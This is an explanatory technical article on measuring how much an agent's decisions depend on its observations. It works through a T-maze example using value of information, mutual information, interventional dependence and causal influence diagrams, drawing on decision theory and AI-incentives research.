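# Measuring how much an agent's decisions depend on each observation

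## What it means for a decision to depend on an observation

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. An *observation* is any variable whose value the agent has available when it decides. Most agents use only some of their many observations, and it is often hard to tell from outside which ones. Researchers in decision analysis, statistics and AI safety have several formal tools for finding out. The *value of information* is how much an agent's best expected score would rise if it could see a variable before deciding. A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of the decision problem that shows which observations could be useful at all. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that one variable, such as an observation, reveals about another, such as an action. *Interventional dependence* is how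 much an agent's actions shift when somebody changes an observation from outside. These four tools can lead to different conclusions about the same agent, even in a simple maze with two arms.

The maze has the shape of a T, and the agent starts at its foot. A pill lies at the end of the left arm or the right arm, equally often, and the agent can see which. It can also see whether the floor is sand or grass. Sand goes with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right 90% of the time; otherwise the floor is the wrong one. Reaching the pill pays 1 and missing it pays 0. (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, built the original as a computer simulation for testing trained software agents, with a floor that matched the pill every time.)

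Three agents walk this maze. The first goes toward the pill. The second goes left if the floor is sand and right if it is grass, wherever the pill is. The third always goes left.

### Three questions in one phrase

Somebody who asks whether an agent's action "depends on" an observation could be asking any of these:

- Does the action vary with the observation?
- Would the action change if somebody changed the observation?
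- Would the agent do worse without the observation?

| Agent | Observation | Does the action vary with it? | Would changing it change the action? | Would the agent do worse without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pill | Pill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follows the pill | Floor | Yes | No | No |
| Follows the floor | Pill | Yes | No | No |
| Follows the floor | Floor | Yes | Yes | Only if it fails to turn to the pill instead |
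| Always goes left | Pill | No | No | No |
| Always goes left | Floor | No | No | No |

The agent that follows the pill goes left on most sandy floors and right on most grassy ones because the pill is usually in that arm. If somebody changes the floor and leaves the pill where it is, the agent still walks to the same arm. An analyst with a log of floors and turns, but no record of the pill, would see its turns match the floor nine times in ten. The agent that follows the floor goes to the pill nine times in ten, but it would make the same turn if somebody moved the pill to the other arm.

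Each answer requires different evidence. We can tell whether the action varies from a log of past runs. To find out whether it would change, we have to change the observation or know the agent's rule. To find out whether the agent would do worse without the observation, we have to compare it with an agent that lacks the observation, and it isn't obvious what that agent should do instead. If the agent that follows the floor can no longer observe it and tosses a coin, it does worse, but if it starts looking at the pill, it does better than before. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, meet the same difficulty with a man who decides whether to water his lawn. They note that comparing how well he does with and without the weather forecast makes sense only if we assume he adapts to each situation.

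### Policies and expected utility

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a *policy* as a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action from what the agent has seen and done so far. The usual notation is π(a | o), the probability of action a given observations o. In the maze, o is a pair, pill and floor, which has four possible values. A deterministic policy assigns one of the two arms to each pair, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such policies. Each of the three agents follows a different one.

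*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks 1999) points out that an agent can choose its actions only on the basis of what it observes and remembers, even though the effects of those actions can depend on anything in the world. A fact can therefore influence the agent's choice only through an observation or memory, and the observation may be unreliable. In the paper's example, an office robot checking for mail misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail that is not there 5% of the time. The floor in the maze is also an unreliable signal about the pill. The paper calls a sequence of actions that an agent carries out unconditionally a straight-line plan. An agent with no sensors can do little else, but an agent with working sensors can also follow such a plan, for example "always go left".

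*Utility* is a number that scores an outcome, and the *expected utility* of a policy is its average score, with each outcome h weighted by its probability:

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h)

Following the pill has an expected utility of 1, following the floor 0.9, and always going left 0.5. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Following the pill is the only optimal policy in this maze, because an agent that turns away from the pill on any of the four pairs will sometimes miss it.

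The units of utility are a convention, so the size of a loss in expected utility is meaningful only once a scale is fixed. Levine gives the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as one reason to model agents as maximising expected utility. Under the theorem, anyone whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if maximising the expectation of some utility function, which is unique only up to a change of scale and zero point. If two outcomes have utilities of 100 and 20 instead of 1 and 0, every policy keeps its rank, but the gaps between policies grow eightyfold.

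### Causal models, seeing and doing

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) ties the arrow to experiment: X points to Y if one can hold all the other variables at some setting and still make a difference to Y by changing X. A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable and puts all the chance into factors outside the system. For the maze the equations are:

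- layout = left or right, by a fair coin
- pill = layout
- floor = sand for a left layout and grass for a right one, except that with probability 0.1 it is the other floor
- turn = π(pill, floor)
- payoff = 1 if turn = pill, otherwise 0

The line for the turn stays open until the agent has a policy.

The model includes the layout to make the pill and the floor two effects of one cause, so that changing the floor does not move the pill and moving the pill does not change the floor. The 90% match alone would not establish this, because the figures would be the same if the builder placed the pill first and then chose a floor to suit it. In that maze, moving the pill before the builder laid the floor would usually change the floor too, and so change the turn of an agent that follows the floor. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues illustrate the general point in *Causality: A Brief Introduction* with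 a sprinkler and a lawn. Knowing how often the sprinkler is on and the grass is green is not enough to work out what switching the sprinkler on would do, because the same probabilities fit a causal arrow in either direction.

To *condition* on sand is to pick out the runs in which the floor happened to be sand. To *intervene*, written do(floor = sand), is to lay sand whatever the layout. Formally, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference*, one deletes the equation for the floor, puts a constant in its place and keeps all the other equations. In the maze the results are:

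P(pill = left | floor = sand) = 0.9

P(pill = left | do(floor = sand)) = 0.5

Sand is not evidence about the pill if someone lays it regardless of the layout. Similarly, in Levine's example, smoke is evidence of fire unless it comes from a smoke machine.

Confusing conditioning with intervening can reverse a conclusion. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and a second treatment to everyone else. Only younger patients ever recover. With the model's one free parameter set to 0.2, the first treatment would cure 40% of all patients if everyone received it, and the second would cure 20%. But in the clinic's records, nobody who received the first treatment recovers, because they are all too old, while 25% of the other patients do. An analyst who only conditions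 on the treatment received will therefore recommend the second, worse treatment.

All this assumes that an intervention on one variable leaves the other equations unchanged. Wang and colleagues warn that this does not always hold in real systems, since giving patients a treatment may also change how they behave. The same problem would arise if an agent could tell a relaid floor from an ordinary one.

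When an agent acts at random, an observation can affect its decision on each run without changing the probability of that decision. Suppose a fourth agent tosses a private coin, then walks to the pill on heads and away from it on tails. If the pill were moved to the other arm, the agent's chance of going left would still be one half. But on any particular run, with the same coin result, the agent would have gone to the other arm. Wang and colleagues call questions about what would happen across all runs *interventional*, and questions about what would have happened in a particular run *counterfactual*. They give the example of a $10,000 prize for calling a coin toss correctly. Calling heads rather than tails doesn't change the odds of winning, but someone who called heads and lost would have won $10,000 by calling tails. The three original agents don't use chance, so for them the two kinds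 of question have the same answer.

### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

*What Is a Macrostate?*, a paper on statistical mechanics, describes the entropy of X as the smallest number of yes-or-no distinctions that will, on average, specify the value of X. The pill's location has an entropy of 1 bit because the pill is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The turn of the agent that always goes left has an entropy of zero.

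Mutual information is the drop in the uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X | Y) is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains the idea with an example in which Alice sends letters to Bob, who sometimes mistakes one letter for another. Mutual information is the amount of information Bob gains per letter. Similarly, an analyst who sees only an agent's turns has to infer the pill's location from them. The turns reveal the location completely if the agent follows the pill, but reveal nothing about it if the agent always goes left. In the second case the turns have zero entropy, and *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* points out that two variables share no information when either has zero entropy.

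Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, and its formula contains no do() operator. It can therefore show whether an action varies with an observation, but not whether the observation influences the action or is only correlated with something else that does.

### The best agent and the agent at hand

An optimal agent gains nothing by looking at the floor in this maze, because the pill is in plain view. This is a claim about the decision problem, so it holds for any agent in the maze. A particular agent's policy may still depend on the floor, and one of the three agents uses only the floor to decide where to turn. Value of information and causal influence diagrams support claims about decision problems, while mutual information and interventional dependence, applied to an agent's actions, describe a particular policy.

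*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction in its definitions, under which a decision problem gives an incentive to respond to a variable only if every optimal policy responds to it. If the floor always matched the pill, following the floor would also earn 1. Some optimal policies would then respond to the pill and others to the floor, so there would be no incentive to respond to either observation, though there would still be one to respond to the layout that determines both. We could not tell from a perfect score in such a maze which of the two rules the agent had learnt.

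A conclusion about the optimal agent applies to an actual agent only to the extent that the actual agent is close to optimal under the same scoring. An actual agent may fall short of optimal, or it may pursue a different goal. Everitt, Fox and colleagues count incentives as only some of the influences on behaviour, alongside limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment. Levine adds that a system trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. An agent that follows the floor collects nine pills in ten, and a short training run might well end before the agent learns to do better.

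An observation can also be valuable even if an agent ignores it. The agent that always goes left would do just as well if the pill were hidden, but the best agent for the maze would do worse. Decision theorists therefore compare the best possible agent with the observation to the best possible agent without it. This makes the value of information well defined, and it means that an observation can be worth a great deal in a problem even if the agent being studied never uses it.

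## Value of information: what an observation is worth

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, turned this comparison into a formula in 1966. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, use it in essentially this form, for a variable X:

VoI(X) = max EU(π) when the agent observes X − max EU(π) when it does not

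Each maximum is over all policies available to the agent, and the rest of the problem, including the agent's other observations, stays the same. The result, in units of utility, is the most the agent should give up to observe X.

In the simplest example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent scores 1 for guessing it correctly. An agent that sees the bit always scores 1, while an agent that doesn't see it scores 0.5 on average, so seeing the bit is worth 0.5.

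An observation is *material* if its value is positive, meaning that removing it would lower the best achievable expected utility. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) extends the test to variables the agent does not currently observe by adding the variable to the agent's observations and checking whether it is material. This extension works only for variables that the decision cannot affect, because an agent cannot, for example, observe its payoff before choosing the turn that produces it.

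### The pill and the floor

In the maze, the best achievable expected utility depends on what the agent can see:

| The agent sees | Best policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either arm | 0.5 |
| Floor only | Left on sand, right on grass | 0.9 |
| Pill only | Toward the pill | 1 |
| Both | Toward the pill | 1 |

Seeing the pill is worth 0.5 to an agent that would otherwise see nothing, and seeing the floor is worth 0.4. The floor's value follows from a rule in Liang's (2022) lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. When two states are equally likely and the agent scores 1 for matching the true one, a signal that is right with probability q is worth q − 1/2.

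The value of each observation changes if the agent already has the other. The pill is worth only 0.1 to an agent that sees the floor, because it helps only on the one walk in ten when the floor is wrong, and the floor is worth 0 to an agent that sees the pill. The separate values of 0.5 for the pill and 0.4 for the floor therefore sum to 0.9, although the pair is worth only 0.5. To get the correct total, we have to add the observations one at a time and measure the value of each given what the agent already has, which gives either 0.4 + 0.1 or 0.5 + 0.

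*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a more everyday example, in which a machine learning system recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe, so it uses a step count from a fitness tracker as a proxy. The system also receives a noisy estimate of walking distance, based only on the step count. This estimate carries information about physical activity, but it has no value to a system that already has the step count. The arrows of a causal influence diagram are sometimes enough to show that an observation has no value, without any numbers.

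If the floor always matched the pill, each observation would be worth 0.5 alone and 0 given the other. Neither would then be material to an agent that sees both, although losing both would halve its score. An engineer who tested the observations one at a time could wrongly conclude that both can be removed. An observation's value is therefore defined only relative to what else the agent can see.

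### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, borrow two terms from the economics of goods. Observations are *substitutes* if having one lowers the value of the other, and *complements* if having one raises it. In their examples, a commuter is deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is probably worth less after the other. Dew point and temperature tend to be complements. Neither is very useful for predicting rain by itself, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

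A small change to the maze gives an extreme case of complements. Suppose the pill and the floor are hidden, and there is a lamp and a bell at the entrance. The lamp is on half the time, and the bell independently rings half the time. The pill is on the left if the lamp is on and the bell rings, or if the lamp is off and the bell is silent; otherwise it is on the right. An agent that observes only the lamp or only the bell still faces even odds, but an agent that observes both knows where the pill is.

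| Maze | Observation | Value alone | Value given the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor matches pill 90% of the time | Pill | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Floor matches pill 90% of the time | Floor | 0.4 | 0 |
| Floor always matches pill | Pill | 0.5 | 0 |
| Floor always matches pill | Floor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lamp and bell | Lamp | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lamp and bell | Bell | 0 | 0.5 |

Van Merwijk and colleagues use the same logical operation, "exclusive or", in their proofs. They make one observation the key to a cipher and the others the coded message, so the agent cannot decode the message without the key.

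Complements make it hard to choose which observations to buy. An agent that buys one observation at a time, and only when that observation alone is worth its price, will never buy the lamp. Chen and Waggoner show that this difficulty is general. When the observations are substitutes, a fast algorithm can find a selection within a budget that is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best one. When they are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best value unless it checks the value of exponentially many combinations.

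Whether two observations are substitutes or complements also depends on what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose the agent cannot see the pill but can see two patches of floor, one near and one far, each with its own independent 10% chance of being the wrong kind. If the pill is equally likely to be in either arm, the near patch is worth 0.4. The far patch then adds nothing, because if the two disagree, both arms are equally likely and the agent can do no better than follow the near patch. The patches are substitutes in this case. They are complements if the pill is on the left 95% of the time. An agent that sees nothing then goes left and scores 0.95. If it sees grass on the near patch, the probability that the pill is on the left falls to about 68%, a large drop, but left is still the better arm. Each patch alone is therefore worth 0. But if both are grass, the pill is on the right with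 a probability of about 81%, and the agent should turn right, so together the patches are worth 0.031.

*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves the general rule behind this reversal for agents with a finite list of actions. If no reading of an observation would change the agent's best action, that observation is worth 0 by itself, and having it can raise the value of another observation or leave it unchanged, but not lower it. The paper's worked example has three states and three actions, one of them a safe choice. At a belief where the safe choice is clearly best, one observation cannot change the action, yet having it raises the other's value from 0.068 to 0.085. At a belief balanced between the two risky actions, each observation is worth 2.5 alone, and having either one cuts the other's value to about 0.09 because it removes most of the uncertainty that the other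 would have reduced. An observation that can change the action does not always lower the other's value, however. At a third belief, both observations can change the action but they are still complements, because one bears on whether to take the first risky action and the other on whether to take the second.

Zero values like the near patch's arise because the agent has only a few actions to choose from. Liang also works out the case of an agent that guesses a number and is penalized by the square of its error. If the number is normally distributed with variance v, and the agent gets a reading with independent normal noise of variance w, the reading is worth v²/(v + w). This is positive however noisy the reading is, because every shift in belief moves the best guess a little.

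### Free information cannot hurt a lone agent

None of the values so far has been negative. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a proof that none could be, in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. Someone who knows only that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse can assign one probability to its winning, and someone who also knows many other relevant facts can assign a different one. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, which implies that both probabilities are correct. He asked why, on that view, anyone should prefer to bet using the probability based on more evidence.

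Good's answer was that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking first, if looking is free. The proof takes a few lines. Write s for the state of the world, e for what the agent would see and a for an action, and let

f(a, e) = Σ P(s, e) · U(a, s), summed over s

This is how much action a contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the agent would see e. An agent that does not look must take one action in all cases. Call the best such action a*; it earns Σ f(a*, e), summed over e. An agent that looks can choose a different action for each e, so it earns Σ maxₐ f(a, e). For every e, f(a*, e) is no greater than maxₐ f(a, e), and therefore

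Σ f(a*, e) ≤ Σ maxₐ f(a, e)

In the original maze, going left contributes 0.45 to the expected reward when the floor is sand and 0.05 when it is grass, and going right contributes the reverse. Always choosing the same arm gives 0.5, while choosing the better arm for each floor gives 0.9. The two values are equal only if one action is at least as good as any other whatever the agent sees. Observing can't lower the best expected reward, because the agent can always act as if it hadn't looked.

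Ayer asked about using evidence we already have, whereas Good's proof is about gathering more. Good answered this objection by comparing existing evidence to a written record and arguing that consulting the record is itself a free observation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies several earlier versions of the result, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. The result also applies to the off-switch game, a model in which a machine can gain by letting a human decide whether to switch it off.

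The proof depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook, which Skyrms illustrates in *The Value of Knowledge*. First, observing something must not change it. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, but he uses it up by lighting it to check that it works. Second, the agent must expect to learn properly from what it observes. Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, so he has good reason not to listen. Third, the agent must expect to choose well given what it learns. A compulsive loser who always picks the worst action on the evidence would do better with less of it.

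### When knowing more makes an agent worse off

The word "lone" matters because other people may act differently when they know what the agent can see. Suppose the maze has an owner who supplies the pills and opens it only if he expects to lose the pill on at most 60% of walks. He opens it to an agent that can see neither the pill nor the floor, and that agent scores 0.5. If he knows the agent can see the floor, he expects it to win 90% of the time, so he keeps the maze shut and the agent scores 0. Being able to see the floor lowers this agent's score by 0.5, although a secret look would have raised it by 0.4. Casinos treat card counters in much the same way. The inequality in Good's proof still holds, but it doesn't apply to this comparison because it assumes the same probabilities for the states of the world with and without the observation, and here the owner's decision to open the maze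 depends on whether the agent can see the floor.

The agent could promise the owner to ignore the floor, but once inside it would have a strong incentive to look down. If it could bind itself to a policy that the owner could check, observing the floor would be valuable again. For example, it could commit to following the floor on a quarter of its walks and tossing a coin on the rest. It would then win exactly 60% of the time, the most the owner will tolerate.

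Decision theorists disagree about a related problem involving predictors. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. An experimenter has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if her test predicted that the chooser would take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise. Skyrms adds an offer to let the chooser look inside the opaque box first, and the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. He assumes only that the accuracy is above 60%. Suppose it is 90%.

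*Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by their expected value conditional on taking them. Without a peek, taking the opaque box alone has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both has one of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so an evidential chooser takes one box. After a peek, though, the prediction gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. If she sees the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if she sees an empty box, it pays $1,000 instead of nothing. She can foresee that she would take both either way, and people who take both usually find the opaque box empty. Peeking therefore has an expected value of $101,000, which is $799,000 less than not peeking, so she declines to peek even though it is free.

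*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action only by what it causes. The choice can't change whether the money is in the box, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000, so a causal chooser takes both whether or not she peeks. The peek is therefore worth 0 to her, and she has no reason to refuse it. Skyrms proves that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory in general, provided that the information is free and tells the agent only about the state of the world. He regards the evidential chooser's refusal to peek as an embarrassment for the evidential theory. An evidential theorist can reply that choosers who refuse the peek receive $900,000 on average, while causal choosers receive $101,000.

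The dispute depends on timing. By the time of the offer, nothing the chooser does can change the contents of the box. But if she could settle her policy before the experimenter made the prediction, and the prediction responded to that policy, her policy would help cause the contents, and a causal theorist would also want to be someone who takes one box. A chooser who could commit to taking one box whatever she saw would lose nothing by peeking. As with the owner of the maze, the harm comes from how she would be expected to use the information.

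### When one signal is better for every purpose

Howard's formula compares observations for one decision problem at a time. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell asked when one signal is at least as good as another for every problem. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states his answer using the concept of *garbling*. A signal Q is a garbling of a signal P if someone who saw only P's reading could add random noise to it and produce a reading with the same reliability as Q's. Blackwell's theorem is that every expected-utility maximiser does at least as well with P as with Q, in every decision problem, if and only if Q is a garbling of P.

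In the maze, the floor is a garbling of the pill. Anyone who sees the pill can produce a signal as reliable as the real floor by naming the matching floor 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. Similarly, a floor that is right 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time but that the agent misreads on one walk in eight.

If Q is a garbling of P, an agent with P can add the noise itself and then do whatever it would have done with Q, so it cannot be worse off. For the other half of the theorem, Liang gives a geometric proof that if Q is not a garbling of P, then Q is strictly better for some utility function.

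Most pairs of signals have no ranking in this sense. Liang sets an exercise in which changing the utility function reverses the ranking of two signals. A maze with a third arm shows how this can happen. The pill is equally likely to be in the left, middle or right arm. A white light comes on if the pill is on the left, and a blue light comes on if it is on the right. An agent that scores 1 for correctly saying whether the pill is on the left can average 2/3 by always saying no. The white light raises this to 1, so it is worth 1/3, while the blue light doesn't raise it and is worth 0. These values swap for an agent that has to say whether the pill is on the right.

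More signals become comparable if we narrow the range of problems. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) contrasts Blackwell's order with Erich Lehmann's, which ranks more pairs of signals but covers only problems where states and actions both run from low to high and higher actions are worth more in higher states. Choosing a stronger drug for a more severe illness is roughly this kind of problem.

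Blackwell's order also doesn't account for the agent's other observations. The lamp by itself reveals nothing about the pill, so a floor that is right 90% of the time ranks above it. But to an agent that can already hear the bell, the lamp is worth 0.5 and such a floor only 0.4. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, show when one signal is at least as good as another whatever else the agent can observe. Every reading of the better signal must either reveal the state or include all the information that the other signal's reading would have given the agent. A view of the pill always reveals the layout, so it meets this condition against any other signal.

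An even stricter requirement applies to groups. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) examines when a signal is better for every member of a group of agents who learn from one another, in all decision problems and all equilibria. Any such signal is also better in Blackwell's sense, but a signal that is at least as good for any agent deciding alone may still leave some member of the group worse off.

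### What the measure leaves out

Howard's formula gives the value of an observation to the best agent for a problem, which can differ from how much a particular agent depends on it. When the pill is in view, the floor has a value of 0, but scrambling the floor would lower the score of the agent that follows it from 0.9 to 0.5.

Changing the utility function can also change the measure by more than a rescaling. Suppose a pill on the left is worth 20 and a pill on the right is still worth 1. An agent that sees only grass now does better to go left, because a 10% chance of 20 is worth more than a 90% chance of 1. The value of observing the floor drops from 0.4 to 0, even though the floor predicts the pill's position as well as before and carries the same number of bits about it. Reporting the value of an observation to an AI system therefore requires an assumption about what the system is trying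 to achieve, and if that assumption is wrong, the reported value may be wrong too.

An observation can determine everything an agent does and still have no value. If both arms of the maze contain a pill, an agent that goes left on sand and right on grass scores 1 on every walk, and no policy can beat it. The floor determines each turn, but the agent could also score 1 without observing the floor, so the observation is worth 0. If an overseer cares which arm the agent enters for a reason not included in the payoffs, the value of information does not show that the floor controls that choice.

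## Causal influence diagrams: which observations can matter

Calculating the value of an observation requires a probability for every state and a utility for every outcome. An analyst who wants to know whether an applicant's gender is of any use to a recruitment system may have neither, but may still know which variables affect which. A causal influence diagram records that knowledge, and the analyst can follow its arrows to see whether gender could be useful to the system.

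### Nodes and arrows

The diagram is a causal graph with no cycles and three types of node. *Decision nodes* are the agent's choices. *Utility nodes* are the scores whose sum the agent tries to maximise, and no arrows leave them. All other variables are *structure nodes*, which many writers call chance nodes.

Arrows into structure nodes and utility nodes stand for direct influence, as in any causal graph. An arrow into a decision is an *information link*, and it means that the agent has the variable's value when it decides. The agent may or may not use that value. In the original maze, where the agent can see both the pill and the floor, the arrows are:

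- layout → pill and layout → floor
- pill → turn and floor → turn
- pill → payoff and turn → payoff

The turn is the decision node and the payoff is the utility node, so the second line contains the information links. The diagram does not include the 90% figure, so it also describes a maze whose floor matches the pill 51% of the time and one whose floor always matches it.

### Chains, forks and colliders

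To find useless observations, we need to tell from the graph whether one variable can carry information about another, given what the agent already knows. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published the standard rule for this, *d-separation*, in 1988. The rule is applied to the paths between the two variables. A path is any sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. The way the arrows meet at each node on a path affects whether information can pass through it.

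In a *chain*, A → B → C, knowing the middle node blocks the path. In the fitness tracker, the chain is activity → step count → distance estimate, so knowing the step count blocks the path.

A *fork*, A ← B → C, works the same way. The floor is evidence about the pill because both depend on the layout, but someone who knows the layout learns nothing more about the pill from the floor.

In a *collider*, A → B ← C, the path between A and C is closed until the agent learns B. In the maze with the lamp and the bell, the lamp and the bell together determine where the pill is, so the arrows are lamp → pill ← bell. The lamp and the bell are independent, so the agent learns nothing about the lamp from hearing the bell. But if it also sees the pill on the left, it can work out that the lamp is on. Learning an effect of B opens the path too. If this maze also has a floor that matches the pill 90% of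 the time, an agent that hears the bell and sees sand can be 90% sure that the lamp is on.

Put formally, a set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains

- a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z, or
- a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Z *d-separates* X from Y, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given Z in every model with this graph. If any path stays open, X and Y are *d-connected*, and they are dependent given Z in at least one model with this graph. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) cites a result that they are dependent in almost all such models.

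### Testing an observation

The test for a useless observation applies d-separation to the decision. Let O be the set of everything the agent observes before decision D, and let U_D be the utility nodes downstream of D. An observation X is *nonrequisite* if

X ⊥ U_D | {D} ∪ O \ {X}

This means that the decision and the other observations together block every path from X to any utility that the decision can affect. If any of these paths is open, X is *requisite*.

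The test leaves out utilities that are not downstream of the decision because the agent can't affect them. If the maze also paid a bonus on sandy days, the agent could use the floor to predict much of its total score, but no turn would change the bonus. The test conditions on the decision to block the path floor → turn → payoff. That path exists only if the agent uses the floor, so it can't be a reason to use the floor. X itself must stay out of the conditioning set. Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 test conditions on all the observations, including X, and Everitt and colleagues point out that, taken literally, it can miss an observation the agent needs.

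For the floor in the original maze, the conditioning set is the turn and the pill. Four paths lead from the floor to the payoff:

| Path | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| floor → turn → payoff | Turn |
| floor → turn ← pill → payoff | Pill |
| floor ← layout → pill → payoff | Pill |
| floor ← layout → pill → turn → payoff | Pill and turn |

The turn is a collider on the second path, so conditioning on it opens the path there, but the pill blocks the path one step later. All four paths are closed, so the floor is nonrequisite. The pill is requisite because it has a direct arrow to the payoff, with no node in between to block it.

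If the agent can't see the pill, the arrow from pill to turn disappears and the pill is no longer in the conditioning set. The path floor ← layout → pill → payoff is then open, so the floor becomes requisite. This agrees with the earlier calculation, which gave the floor a value of 0 when the agent could see the pill and 0.4 when it couldn't.

A nonrequisite observation X is worthless because, given the agent's other observations, each action has the same expected utility whatever X is, so the action that is best without X is still best with it. Dropping such observations also makes the best policy easier to find. In the maze, only four of the 16 deterministic policies ignore the floor, and one of those four is optimal.

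### Sound and complete

A graphical test is *sound* if it never rules out something that could occur in a model with that graph. It is *complete* if it rules out everything the graph alone can rule out. Everitt and colleagues proved that the test for requisite observations is sound and complete when there is a single decision. To test a variable the agent doesn't yet observe, one first adds an arrow from it to the decision.

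Completeness means that if an observation passes the test, at least one set of probabilities and utilities on that graph gives it a positive value. It may still have no value under the actual probabilities and utilities. For example, when the floor always matches the pill, observing the pill has no value to an agent that can see the floor, but the pill is still requisite because the graph is the same as before.

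The proof constructs suitable numbers for any graph in which X is requisite. Such a graph has an open path from X to some utility node and a directed path from the decision to that node. If the open path has no colliders, the construction places a fair coin on it and copies the outcome along the path to X and to the utility node. As with the hidden bit earlier, the agent scores 1 if its decision matches the coin, so seeing X raises its expected score by 0.5. If the open path has colliders, the construction uses the kind of cipher described earlier, with X as the key.

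This extra work is necessary because d-connection guarantees only that X and the utility can be dependent. Suppose a pill is worth 2 on sand and 1 on grass. The payoff depends on the floor even when the agent can see the pill, but the agent should walk to the pill on either floor. A proof of completeness must therefore include numbers for which observing X changes the best action. An earlier attempt by Nielsen and Jensen skipped this step. Two other groups independently reached the same result in 2020.

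### Response incentives

Variables that the agent never sees can still affect what it does. The layout of the maze determines where the pill is, so an agent that follows the pill would have turned the other way if the layout had been different. Everitt and colleagues define *response incentives* to cover such variables. A policy *responds* to X if, for some setting of the chance factors, some intervention do(X = x) would change the agent's action while those factors stay fixed. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

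The graphical test has two steps:

1. Delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations.
2. Look for a directed path from X to the decision in what is left.

If there is no such path, X cannot have a response incentive. This test is sound because at least one optimal policy ignores all the nonrequisite observations, and a change in X can affect the decision under that policy only along the remaining arrows. If there is such a path, some set of numbers on the graph gives X a response incentive, so this test is complete too.

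In the original maze, the first step deletes the arrow from floor to turn. The path layout → pill → turn remains, so the layout and the pill can have response incentives but the floor cannot. The agent that follows the floor does respond to it, but its policy is not optimal.

Value of information requires only a reason to react to a variable, while a response incentive also requires a route by which the variable can influence the decision. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. It would help to know whether students will fall ill, but the lecturer can't find out in advance, so illness has no response incentive. The lecturer does know what the reviewers thought of a recent paper, but has no reason to take that into account, so it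 has no response incentive either. The number of graduate students in the class is both useful to know and available, so it has a response incentive.

The direction of the arrows matters more for response incentives than for value of information. If the agent can see only the floor, the floor is worth 0.4 both in the original maze and in the variant where the builder lays the floor to suit the pill. But the best policy responds to the pill only in the variant, because only the variant has a directed path from pill to floor to turn. Carey gives a similar pair of diagrams that have the same probabilities under every policy but different response incentives. The test for response incentives requires causal arrows, while the test for requisite observations works even if the arrows show only which variables are associated.

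### Predicting grades

The main worked example in *Agent Incentives* is a university that uses a model to predict the grades of applicants. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this hypothetical group of students, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender has no effect on any of these. The arrows are:

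- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade and gender → predicted grade
- predicted grade → accuracy

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. Gender is nonrequisite because every path from it to accuracy is blocked by either the predicted grade or the high school. High school is requisite because its path to accuracy through education and grade is open.

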